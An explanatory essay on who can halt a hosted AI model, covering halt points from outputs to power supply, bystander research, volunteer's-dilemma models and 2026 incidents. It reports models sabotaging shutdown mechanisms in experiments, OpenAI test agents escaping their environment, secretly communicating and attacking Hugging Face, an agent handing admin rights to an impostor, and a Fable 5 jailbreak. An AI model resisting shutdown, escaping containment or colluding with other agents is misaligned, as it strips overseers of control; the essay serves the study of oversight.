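# Diffusion of responsibility among developers, cloud hosts and regulators able to stop an AI system

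## Where can a hosted AI model be halted, and who controls each point?

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each party becomes less ready to act because others could act too. Psychologists use the term for emergencies in which several bystanders could help but each may leave it to someone else. Advanced AI raises a similar worry about organisations. One company trains a model, a second may run it in its data centres, a third builds a product on top of it, and several public bodies supervise some part of the arrangement. More than one of them could halt the model, which here means stopping it from running or being used, fully or partly, temporarily or permanently. Whether anyone does so in time depends partly on who controls each point where the model can be halted.

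### The parties and the machinery

The developer is the company that trains the model. EU law uses the term "provider" for the party that puts a model or system on the market, which is often the same company. The cloud host is the company whose data centres run the model or the programs that call on it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product, such as a bank with an AI help desk. Regulators supervise some of these companies under statute. They can rarely halt a system directly, so they order or persuade a company that can. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) divide the chain into seven stages, from chip designers and manufacturers to end users. The roles can also overlap. Google, for instance, trains models and rents out data centres.

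A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Running the weights on a new input to get an output is called inference, and for the largest models it takes racks of specialised processors. Most customers never hold the weights. Their software sends requests over a network and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs. A model used this way is called a hosted model, and whoever controls the servers can withdraw access to it. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, and cannot withdraw access afterwards.

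An agent consists of a model and a program that lets it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this program a harness, which connects the model to files, accounts and software tools and determines which actions the agent can take. The division matters for halting because the model can act only through the program. Perez (2026) gives the example of email in *The Law of Stop*. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and no message leaves until the program that holds the email account carries the request out. Because the program is ordinary software, someone can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

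### Waiting, not knowing, and not being able to act alone

When a harmful system keeps running, an outsider sees only that nobody stopped it. Three different failures can lie behind this.

A party may have the switch and enough information to use it, and still wait. Perez recounts a case in which the switch was simply a marked stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man lay trapped at the foot of the escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the button. He died ten days later.

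The party that can halt an AI system may not know that it should. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and by Perez's account OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

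Or a party knows and is willing, but its switch reaches only part of the system, and somebody else holds the rest.

The remedy depends on why a company has not stopped a system. One that sees the harm and waits may need a legal duty to act rather than better monitoring, but that duty does little if the company cannot see the harm. Perez says any scheme for stopping a system must specify what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. These requirements mostly address companies that do not know about the harm or cannot act alone. They do less about waiting, because a party that is allowed to stop a system is also free to leave it running.

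### From the model's output to the power supply

Perez distinguishes six places where someone can halt an agentic system: the model's output, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. A halt further down this list generally leaves the agent fewer ways to continue but disrupts more people unconnected to the problem. Curl and Rozenshtein make a related point about policy in general: interventions further upstream are blunter.

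**The model's output.** A halt here blocks or replaces what the model produces before it reaches the customer's program. The developer usually controls this point for a hosted model, though a deployer can add its own checks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories) in front of it, which diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model and left other requests unaffected. A developer can also have software monitor the output and alert a person. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which an AI monitor reads the model's written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

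Telling a model to stop is a much weaker measure than blocking its output. Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiments Perez summarises, ran more than one hundred thousand trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving the instruction into the system prompt, which contains the developer's or deployer's standing orders, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were contrived, so the results don't show how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown at a rate of roughly 16%, among the lowest rates for the kinds of misbehaviour measured. Agents may also obey a stop instruction from someone with no authority to give it. In one documented deployment, a stranger changed his display name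 to match the owner's and told the agent to shut itself down. The agent did so, and also deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges.

**The interfaces to tools.** An agent reaches an email account, a database or a payment service with credentials, the passwords and digital keys that the deployer has given it. The deployer or the company that runs the tool can revoke each credential separately. A bank, for example, can refuse an agent's instructions without having a contract with the developer or knowing that an AI model is involved. This is the most precise of the six points, because revoking a credential ends the agent's use of one tool while the model keeps running and can still use any tool whose credentials work. Revocation doesn't stop instructions the agent has already sent.

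**The program's server** is either the deployer's own machine or, more often, one rented from a cloud host. The deployer can stop the program by ending its process, and a host can stop it by suspending the machine or the customer's account, which hosts' contracts commonly allow. That copy of the program then takes no new actions, but other copies may continue. Deployers often package a program in containers, identical bundles that cloud software starts, moves and replaces automatically, and A-Team Insight points out that containers running a model may restart elsewhere. The program may also consist of several programs, each of which a different company can operate. Perez lists the software that drives the model, the connectors through which it calls tools and the services behind those connectors.

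**Accounts, keys and listings.** Access controls, which Perez's six sites leave implicit, sit between the program and the model. For a hosted model, they are the controls that developers can use most easily. A developer can suspend a user's account or revoke an API key, the secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Every program that uses a revoked key loses the model at once. A cloud company that sells other firms' models through its marketplace can take down a model's listing, though this may not cut off existing customers. All these controls spare other customers, but they can only sort customers by facts that the company has on record. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew the models from everyone.

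**The model's servers.** The developer controls the servers if it runs its own data centres, and otherwise shares control with a cloud host. Closing the network address that receives requests, or removing the weights from the machines' memory, halts the model. Every customer of that service then loses it, including those using it properly. The weights stay in storage, so the service can return as soon as someone reloads them. The customers' programs also keep running, but get no answers. Depending on how they were written, some will stop with an error, some will keep retrying, and some will switch to a different model.

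Whoever owns or leases the hardware can halt a model by taking the **processors** away from the customer. For rented capacity, that is the cloud host. The host can do this without understanding the model, but a host that sees only busy processors and encrypted traffic cannot easily tell a harmful workload from a valuable one. Perez also cites proposals to build off-switches into AI chips, which could give some control to whoever had the authority to operate them.

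**The power supply.** A data-centre operator can cut the power to a rack or a building, and an electricity company can cut it to a site. Large data centres have backup batteries and generators, so a cut from outside may have no effect for hours. Once the power does fail, every tenant in the building loses it. According to A-Team Insight, powers to shut down a data centre could work against a workload concentrated in one country, but a service spread over several cloud regions may reroute its traffic from the affected region to the others.

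### A retailer's ordering agent

Suppose a furniture retailer builds an agent that restocks its warehouses and refunds customers for damaged goods. The agent runs on Cloud A, in the same account as the retailer's web shop. For each decision, it calls a model that the model's developer serves from Cloud B. One Saturday night, a supplier changes the units in its catalogue from single chairs to pallets of forty. The agent keeps ordering the same number of units, so each order is for forty times too many chairs. It reorders every hour because the stock count won't rise until a delivery arrives, and the supplier's system accepts each order automatically.

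| Who acts alone | How | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Revokes the agent's login to the supplier | New chair orders | Refunds and emails; accepted orders |
| Retailer | Shuts down the program | New actions by that copy | Accepted orders; refunds in the bank's queue; any copy that Cloud A's software restarts |
| Cloud A | Suspends the retailer's account | The program, and the web shop with it | Accepted orders; queued refunds |
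| Developer | Revokes the retailer's API key | The model's answers to this retailer | The program, which may finish steps the model has already chosen, or switch to another model |
| Cloud B | Closes the model's servers | The model, for every customer they serve | The program, as above; the same model in other regions and clouds |
| Supplier | Rejects or cancels the retailer's orders | Chair orders, including those not yet shipped | Refunds and emails; the agent |

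The retailer has the best controls for halting the system, but it needs the supplier's help with chairs it has already ordered. The developer and Cloud B, the two companies with the most AI expertise, can do nothing about those chairs. Gulf News published a similar hypothetical in which halting an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, and the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, complete or still possible to stop. Likewise, halting changes to customer records does not undo those already made. A dashboard showing no activity can make the trouble seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

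A badly timed halt can also do damage. If the developer cuts off the model halfway through a refund, the customer's record may show the money as paid when the bank has sent nothing. Perez compares such systems to chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so the law requires operators to shut down in a safe sequence.

In this example, knowledge is divided among several parties, just as control is. The developer receives a stream of requests about chairs but doesn't know how many the retailer needs. Cloud A sees a program using a normal amount of computing. The retailer has the sales figures that would expose the mistake, but nobody is reading them on a Saturday night. The person most likely to notice is a clerk at the supplier, looking at an order for several thousand chairs from a customer who usually takes sixty. The clerk could put the order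 on hold, but could also reasonably assume that the retailer knows what it needs, or that its staff will spot the error by Monday. A regulator would hear about the mistake weeks later, if ever.

All three failures can therefore occur in one weekend. The developer and Cloud A do not know about the problem, the retailer cannot undo the damage alone, and the supplier's clerk waits. Investigators who asked only who had the power to stop the agent would identify four or five parties but learn very little about what went wrong.

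### One model on several clouds

A developer may sell the same model through its own API and through several cloud companies' marketplaces, such as Amazon's Bedrock. Each channel has its own servers, copy of the weights, accounts and keys. If the developer revokes a customer's key on its own service, the customer may still be able to buy the model through a marketplace, where the cloud company issues the credentials. How much the developer can do there alone depends on its contract with the cloud company and on which of them operates the servers. Halting the model completely requires an action on every channel, and staff at other companies may have to take some of those actions.

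A cloud host can remove a model from its own data centres, but its customers can move to a competitor that also offers it. Deployers who worry about outages often write their programs to switch to a second supplier automatically when the first stops responding. These programs switch whether the first supplier has broken down or has deliberately halted the model. A retailer's AI agent might therefore carry on ordering chairs through another cloud within seconds, without anyone having decided that it should.

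A host that halted a model first would lose customers while the model stayed available elsewhere, so each host has some excuse to wait for the developer, who can at least ask all the channels offering it to act together. The developer, however, may regard a problem in one host's data centre as that host's responsibility.

### Released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can halt the model as a whole. The developer can delete the download page, and a platform such as Hugging Face can remove its copy, but copies on other people's computers remain, and anyone who has one can copy it again. The developer has no list of those people and no API key to revoke. Its output filters run as separate software on its own servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies, and a person who holds the weights can train the model further to remove some of the restraint from its original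 training. For businesses, Gulf News concludes that a provider's promise of a shutdown should explain its limits, because the provider controls its own service but not versions that others operate.

Each running copy of an open-weight model can still be stopped by whoever controls its server, processors or electricity, or, if it is part of an agent, its credentials for the services it uses. But there is no single place from which to stop every copy. The developer's last effective decision about halting an open-weight model is the decision to release it, so the question of who should act later is mainly about hosted models.

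### The UK's advice on pulling the plug

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the computer-security arm of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unsanctioned actions. It expects to replace this advice with formal guidance. It wrote that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent as soon as they detect an incident or receive a report of one. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency added that this may take more than ending the AI process. It asked for controls that can rapidly restrict network access and cut communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs the model.

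For the retailer, that means shutting down the program and cutting off its access to the supplier, the bank and the developer's API. The retailer can do all of this without asking anyone. The NCSC also recommends preparations, several of which make a later halt narrower or faster. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, so that someone can cut off one agent and leave the others working. Credentials should be short-lived, so that any that people forget to revoke soon expire. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises keeping the agent's program, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service apart where possible. That separation also gives the organisation separate points at which it can stop the agent.

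Two NCSC recommendations deal with people who do not know that they should act. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants real-time monitoring and named individuals or groups responsible for what the agent does. It also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for third parties to trace, for instance by using internet addresses that outsiders can look up. This would help a victim identify an agent's owner and call someone better able to stop it. Hugging Face had no such lead in July.

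Britain's NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Later that year, in a shorter document based on that work, the NCSC told organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

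Homeland Security News Wire proposes that organisations test their shutdown plans with a stand-down drill, in which they order their agents to stop and then check that the agents can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything. It recommends drilling agents in teams because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to work separately. Commenting on the August advice in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx compared an agent to a new user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. He said that someone must be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting".

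A retailer can appoint that person for its own agent. The NCSC's August advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments in which autonomous agents run, and they have no authority to appoint anyone at their cloud host, the developer or the chair supplier.

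## Do people and organisations hold back when others could act?

The clerk who leaves a strange order for the retailer to sort out is in a similar position to a passer-by at an accident. Psychologists have run experiments on passers-by since the 1960s, and game theorists have worked out what a purely self-interested passer-by would do. There is less research on organisations, although most of the parties that can halt a hosted model are companies and public bodies.

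### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death on a residential street in New York. The *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had witnessed the attack and that none had called the police. Commentators at the time took this as proof that city life made people callous, though later historians doubted the newspaper's account. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suggested that the number of witnesses might itself have caused the inaction. Each neighbour could see lights and figures in other windows, and so had reason to think that others shared the duty to help and the blame for not helping. Each could also suppose that somebody had already called.

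To test whether people hold back when others could help, Darley and Latané placed 72 students in separate rooms, supposedly to discuss personal problems at college over an intercom. The experimenter promised not to listen, and every voice the participant heard in the discussion was a recording. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. Some participants believed that nobody else was listening, while others believed that one or four more students could hear. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants couldn't find out what those students were doing. Darley and Latané timed how long each participant took to leave the room and tell an assistant, and stopped the experiment after six minutes.

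| Listeners, including the participant | Reported before the voice cut out | Average response time | Chance that at least one listener in such a group reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for imaginary groups, in which at least one of n listeners reports with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n if each reports with probability P. By the time the voice cut out, about two minutes in, a victim with five listeners was almost exactly as likely to have help coming as a victim with one, because each of the five was less likely to report. But help came more slowly with five listeners. After 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about an even chance that help was on its way, while a victim with five had no chance.

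The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping when the experiment ended. But no student who had not reported the emergency within three minutes ever did. Students who believed that others could hear said afterwards that this had made no difference to them. The figures show that it did, which is a reason for caution when people explain after an accident why they waited.

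### Calm faces and the fear of looking foolish

People in groups also fail to act because they take their cue from each other. Each person is unsure whether anything is wrong, sees that the others look calm and concludes that nothing is, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, also from 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported it, compared with one in ten of those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. The students with the actors probably weren't leaving the danger to others, since they were breathing the smoke themselves.

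Pluralistic ignorance cannot explain the seizure results, because the students could neither see nor hear one another. Fear of embarrassment is harder to rule out. Some students worried about looking foolish by overreacting, or about spoiling the experiment by leaving the intercom. But students who thought they were alone ran the same risks, and all of them eventually came out. Darley and Latané suggest that a lone listener's sense of responsibility easily outweighed the fear of embarrassment, while a student who knew others were listening felt less pressure to help and was torn between helping and avoiding embarrassment.

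All three can occur when an AI system misbehaves. A cloud host may see that the developer has left a model running and infer that the developer has investigated, while the host's silence reassures the developer in the same way. More information would help in that case, but it would do little for an engineer who knows that something is wrong and is afraid of taking down a profitable service over a false alarm. That engineer needs an assurance that nobody will punish an honest mistake. And if each company thinks that halting the model is the other's job, both may do nothing even if they are well informed and unafraid.

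### How strong is the effect outside the laboratory?

In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from bystander experiments with more than 7,700 participants. They found that the presence of others lowered helping by 0.35 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when the attacker was present and when the helper risked physical harm. Fischer and colleagues suggest this is because people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly, and their alarm pushes them to act.

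An earlier experiment by Fischer shows how much less likely people can be to help when someone else is present. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to the British Psychological Society, when the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who sat alone went to help her, against 6% of those who sat with another person. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

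A misbehaving AI agent more often produces an odd log entry or an order that seems too big than an obvious physical threat, and the person who halts the system risks money and reputation rather than injury. The synthesis found a stronger bystander effect in situations like these. But the effect was weaker among bystanders who were not strangers, and a developer and its cloud host know each other well.

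Fifty years of experiments had mostly not measured whether a victim would get help from anyone at all. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined this question using security-camera footage from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. Camera operators had orders to record every public conflict, however mild. From 1,225 clips, the researchers kept 219 that showed a dispute from its early stages, before any police or paramedics had arrived. In 90.9% of these, at least one bystander intervened, for example by blocking a blow, pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1.

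The study has limits, most of which Philpot and colleagues point out. The cameras covered city centres full of bars, where some of the bystanders had probably been drinking, and the researchers counted even a calming gesture as an intervention. They also did not compare people in groups with people alone, so their result does not contradict the laboratory finding. On average, a clip showed sixteen bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened, but the victim usually got help.

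Even when each bystander is unlikely to help, a victim in a crowd can still get help because so many people are present. But there may be only four or five parties able to halt a given AI system, and they are poor substitutes for one another because each can halt a different part of it.

### An escalator that anyone could stop

A man died after a fall on an escalator at Davis station in Somerville in February 2026. Anyone was allowed to press the stop button, so the case had almost none of the complications of stopping an AI system. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before a passer-by called the emergency number, roughly eighteen minutes after the fall. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m.

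This case only partly fits diffusion of responsibility. Twelve people came by in eighteen minutes, an average of one every minute and a half, so many of them may have been alone with the man, or nearly so. Those who came later could have assumed that someone before them had already called for help. Two riders pulled at him briefly to try to free him, then moved on, as Perez recounts from the *Boston Globe*'s report. They had evidently seen that he was in trouble, and either did not think of the button or did not know where it was.

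On 31 July a woman fell on the same escalator and her clothing caught in the machinery. This time a fellow rider pressed the stop button, and she was left with a hand injury, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). The button and the rule about who could press it were the same as in February. But WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) describes the rider who pressed it as just ahead of her, and so present from the start. Security video of the earlier death had also been in the news since May, and the transit authority had begun to show riders on station screens where the buttons were and when to press them, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. Two accidents can't show which of these differences mattered, but they make it hard to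 believe that the people of Somerville are unusually callous, or that giving everyone permission to stop a machine is enough to ensure that someone does.

Perez adds that a button anyone can press also makes needless stops more likely, and a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet. Halting most AI systems needlessly is far more damaging, and game-theoretic analysis starts from that damage.

### The volunteer's dilemma

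*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game with n players. If at least one player acts, everybody receives a benefit worth U. Each player who acts loses K, which is smaller than U. If nobody acts, everybody gets nothing. A player alone would certainly act, since U − K is better than nothing. In a group, each player would rather somebody else acted.

Suppose that the players are identical, cannot talk, and each abstains with probability q. A player who acts is certain to end up with U − K. A player who abstains gets U unless all the n − 1 others abstain as well, so the expected payoff is U × (1 − q^(n−1)). If acting paid better than abstaining, everyone would act and q would be zero; if abstaining paid better, nobody would. The players settle at a value of q in between only when the two payoffs are equal:

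U − K = U × (1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = K/U, so each player abstains with probability q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody acts is q^n, which equals (K/U)^(n/(n−1)). If the burden of acting is a fifth of its benefit to each player, K/U is 0.2 and the results are as follows.

| Players | Each abstains | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 4 | 58% | 12% |
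| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 20% |

A larger group is therefore more likely to fail altogether, which is worse than what Darley and Latané measured. In the equation, a player in a group of any size is willing to leave the matter to the others only if they fail with a probability of exactly K/U. The whole group fails less often than that only because this player may also act, and the chance of that shrinks as n grows.

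The players in this model understand the emergency perfectly and are neither embarrassed nor callous, yet they sometimes let it happen. If the model's predictions are right, this makes it more relevant to companies than the psychology is.

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people played the game for money in groups of different sizes. As the theory predicts, each player volunteered less often in a larger group. But the share of groups in which nobody volunteered fell as the groups grew, whereas the theory predicts that it should rise. The researchers explain this with a model in which choices are partly random, so people usually but not always pick the option that pays better. In a big group, a few people volunteer even though it does not pay, and one is enough. For example, if each member of a group of sixty has an independent 5%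 chance of acting, the chance that nobody acts is less than 5%.

The experiment and the camera footage both suggest that large groups are safer than the theory implies, apparently because they contain many chances for somebody to act out of character. Three or four companies have few such chances. Companies also put large decisions through several layers of approval, partly to prevent anyone from acting on impulse.

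### Unequal costs and waiting

Developers, cloud hosts and regulators lose different amounts by stopping an AI system. Suppose that halting a model is worth 10 to both the developer and the host, whoever does it, and that the developer would lose 1 by acting and the host 5. In two equilibria, one party always acts and the other never does. In a third, both act at random, each with a probability that makes the other indifferent between acting and abstaining. The developer must abstain half the time to make the host indifferent, while the host must abstain only a tenth of the time to make the developer indifferent. This result is perverse because the developer is less likely to act even though it would lose less by doing so.

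Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, found that the perverse prediction failed in experiments. Players' behaviour was closer to the common-sense outcome, in which the player best placed to act does so. Unequal costs therefore help a group if everyone can see whose cost is lowest. Diekmann still found some diffusion of responsibility in these games.

Halting an AI system also differs from the basic game in that a company that does nothing at noon can still act at one o'clock. If each of n identical parties loses h for every hour the trouble continues, and halting the system costs whoever does so K, then waiting a little longer costs a party some harm but may save it K if another party acts first. When the expected loss and saving from waiting balance, the average delay before anyone acts is (n − 1)K/(nh). If a halt costs $6 million and the trouble costs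 each party $1 million an hour, two parties take three hours on average, three take four hours, and a very large number take almost six. Each party can expect to lose $6 million in total, exactly what it would have paid to act at the start, so on average it gains nothing by waiting.

Differences between the parties can shorten the wait, depending largely on what they know about each other. *Dragon-Slaying and Ballroom Dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies the case where each person knows only how great a burden acting would be for them. The person with the lightest burden acts first, but only after a delay, because everyone holds out in case somebody else finds the job easier. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1996) assumes that each player's burden and benefit are common knowledge and that time is limited. In this model, someone volunteers at once.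 A developer and its host probably fall between these cases. The host can guess that a halt would lose the developer customers, but it can't see the developer's accounts or its safety staff's findings.

All these models assume that each party would act if it were alone, which fails when most of the harm falls on outsiders. If a host would lose a large customer by halting a workload, but almost nothing if the workload harmed people elsewhere, its K is larger than its U. It will leave the workload running whether or not anyone else could stop it. This looks like diffusion of responsibility from outside, but reducing the number of parties would not change the host's decision.

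### Guards and water inspectors

Engineers add backups because independent safeguards are unlikely to all fail at once. If one guard misses an intruder one time in ten, two guards who work independently both miss him one time in a hundred. Sagan (2004) challenged the assumption of independence in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, where he considered whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure. Each new guard might help a thief from the inside. Managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. Guards who know about one another may shirk, each relying on the others to be alert.

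If a lone guard fails 10% of the time, two guards do worse than one once the other's company raises each guard's failure rate above about 32%. A roughly similar rise occurred in the seizure experiment, where 15% of lone listeners had not reported the seizure by the time the voice cut out, compared with 38% of those with one companion, and the pair did no better than a single person. However, Sagan's paper is an argument supported by examples and does not measure how often guards shirk. A site can also check on its guards, whereas nobody checked on the students in the experiment.

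The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is a documented case of public bodies in this position. In 2014 the city began drawing water from the Flint River without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. The city ran the waterworks, a state department enforced the drinking-water rules, and the regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supervised the state. Federal law also let the EPA issue its own emergency order if state and local authorities had not acted to protect people from contamination that might seriously endanger them.

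A 2016 report by the EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that the agency's regional office had both the authority and enough information to issue an emergency order over drinking water in Flint, Michigan, as early as June 2015 (*Drinking Water Contamination in Flint, Michigan, Demonstrates a Need to Clarify EPA Authority to Issue Emergency Orders to Protect the Public*). The EPA did not issue one until 21 January 2016, three months after the city had gone back to its old water supply. The regional office had believed that the state's actions legally barred it from stepping in, but under the agency's 1991 guidance, the EPA can and should act if a state's actions do not protect the public in time.

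These officials exchanged letters and held calls with the state for months. This did not lead to an order, and may have made one seem less necessary, because a state that answers letters appears to be dealing with the problem. In a further report, *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018), the inspector general partly blamed the delay on the EPA's failure to set out clear roles and responsibilities.

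Flint is weaker evidence for diffusion than it first appears, because the EPA office wrongly thought it had no power to act. That differs from knowing it could act and leaving the work to others. But the legal mistake came from how the power was designed. The EPA could step in only where others had failed, so it first had to judge that a partner agency had not done its job, and officials have many reasons to put off such a judgement.

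### Companies and agencies as bystanders

Much of the bystander research describes people who have seconds to decide, do not know each other and cannot talk. A developer and a cloud host can contact each other, have a contract and expect to keep doing business. They can agree in advance who will halt what, which in Diekmann's game means choosing one of the outcomes where a particular player always acts. The students in separate rooms and the riders at Davis station could not make such an agreement, so their failure to act is weak evidence about companies that have made one.

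The incentive to wait carries over better, since it depends only on who would lose and who would benefit if a party acted. The risk of being sued may strengthen it. A customer whom a host wrongly cuts off knows whom to sue and for how much, whereas the harm from waiting may be spread over many people and hard to trace to any one company. Whether a contract helps depends on its wording. A clause that obliges a named party to act removes the excuse to wait, while one that only reserves a right to suspend service leaves each party as free to hold back as before. A clause that lets one party act only after another has failed to do so could cause the same kind of delay as in Flint.

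The reassuring finding from Philpot and colleagues does not apply to stopping an AI system, because it depends on there being many bystanders and on one helper often being enough. When an agent runs across several companies' systems, one company's halt may stop only part of it. The parties then face a harder problem than the volunteer's dilemma, because several of them have to act, and each may doubt that acting is worthwhile unless the others act too.

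The psychology applies most directly inside each company, where individual people must notice trouble and act on it. An engineer on a night shift might see an ambiguous alert in a channel that a dozen colleagues can also read. The engineer cannot tell whether anyone else is looking into it and does not want to wake a manager for nothing. This closely resembles the seizure experiment, but the engineer also faces the discomfort of colleagues all knowing by morning who raised the alarm. OpenAI's thirty-minute limit on checking such alerts addresses the hesitation, because indecision is no longer a reason to let the agent run. The limit still depends on one of the people who received the alert taking responsibility for it.

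## Who stopped AI systems in the incidents on record?

OpenAI introduced its thirty-minute limit after its on-call staff had investigated an alert, traced it to agents in a test and let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face. In this and three other episodes from 2026, the dates show who could have stopped an AI system, who knew about the problem and how long anyone took to act. Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. Their explanations need more caution than their dates, because a company would rather be thought to have misunderstood a warning than to have understood it and done nothing.

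### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets round its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offered Anthropic's models through its own cloud. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, and he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's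 Fable* (2026).

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The written order, an export-control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. That was about a day after Jassy's call and less than five hours after the written order.

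It is still disputed whether there was an emergency. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Amazon reported that Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models, including two from other developers, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the government had overreacted, though it was Anthropic that had shown her Amazon's report. According to Perez, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding that outsiders could weigh against this evidence.

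Officials may have had other reasons for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to issue an order that some of them already wanted, and the speed of this halt is a poor guide to how fast a government would react to an unexpected warning.

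Anthropic knew about the jailbreak and could have paused Fable 5. It did not, because it thought the jailbreak was minor and wanted the model to stay up, not because it was leaving the decision to Amazon or the government. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. So a system may also keep running because the party in control disagrees that it is dangerous. Naming a decision-maker would settle whose opinion counts but would not end such a disagreement.

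Amazon was more like a bystander. It knew about the jailbreak and could have stopped offering Fable 5 on its own cloud, though the model would still have been available from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. According to Fortune and Axios, Amazon raised the alarm instead, which counts as helping by the standard of the seizure experiment.

Restarting the models took far longer than stopping them. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after Anthropic withdrew it. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

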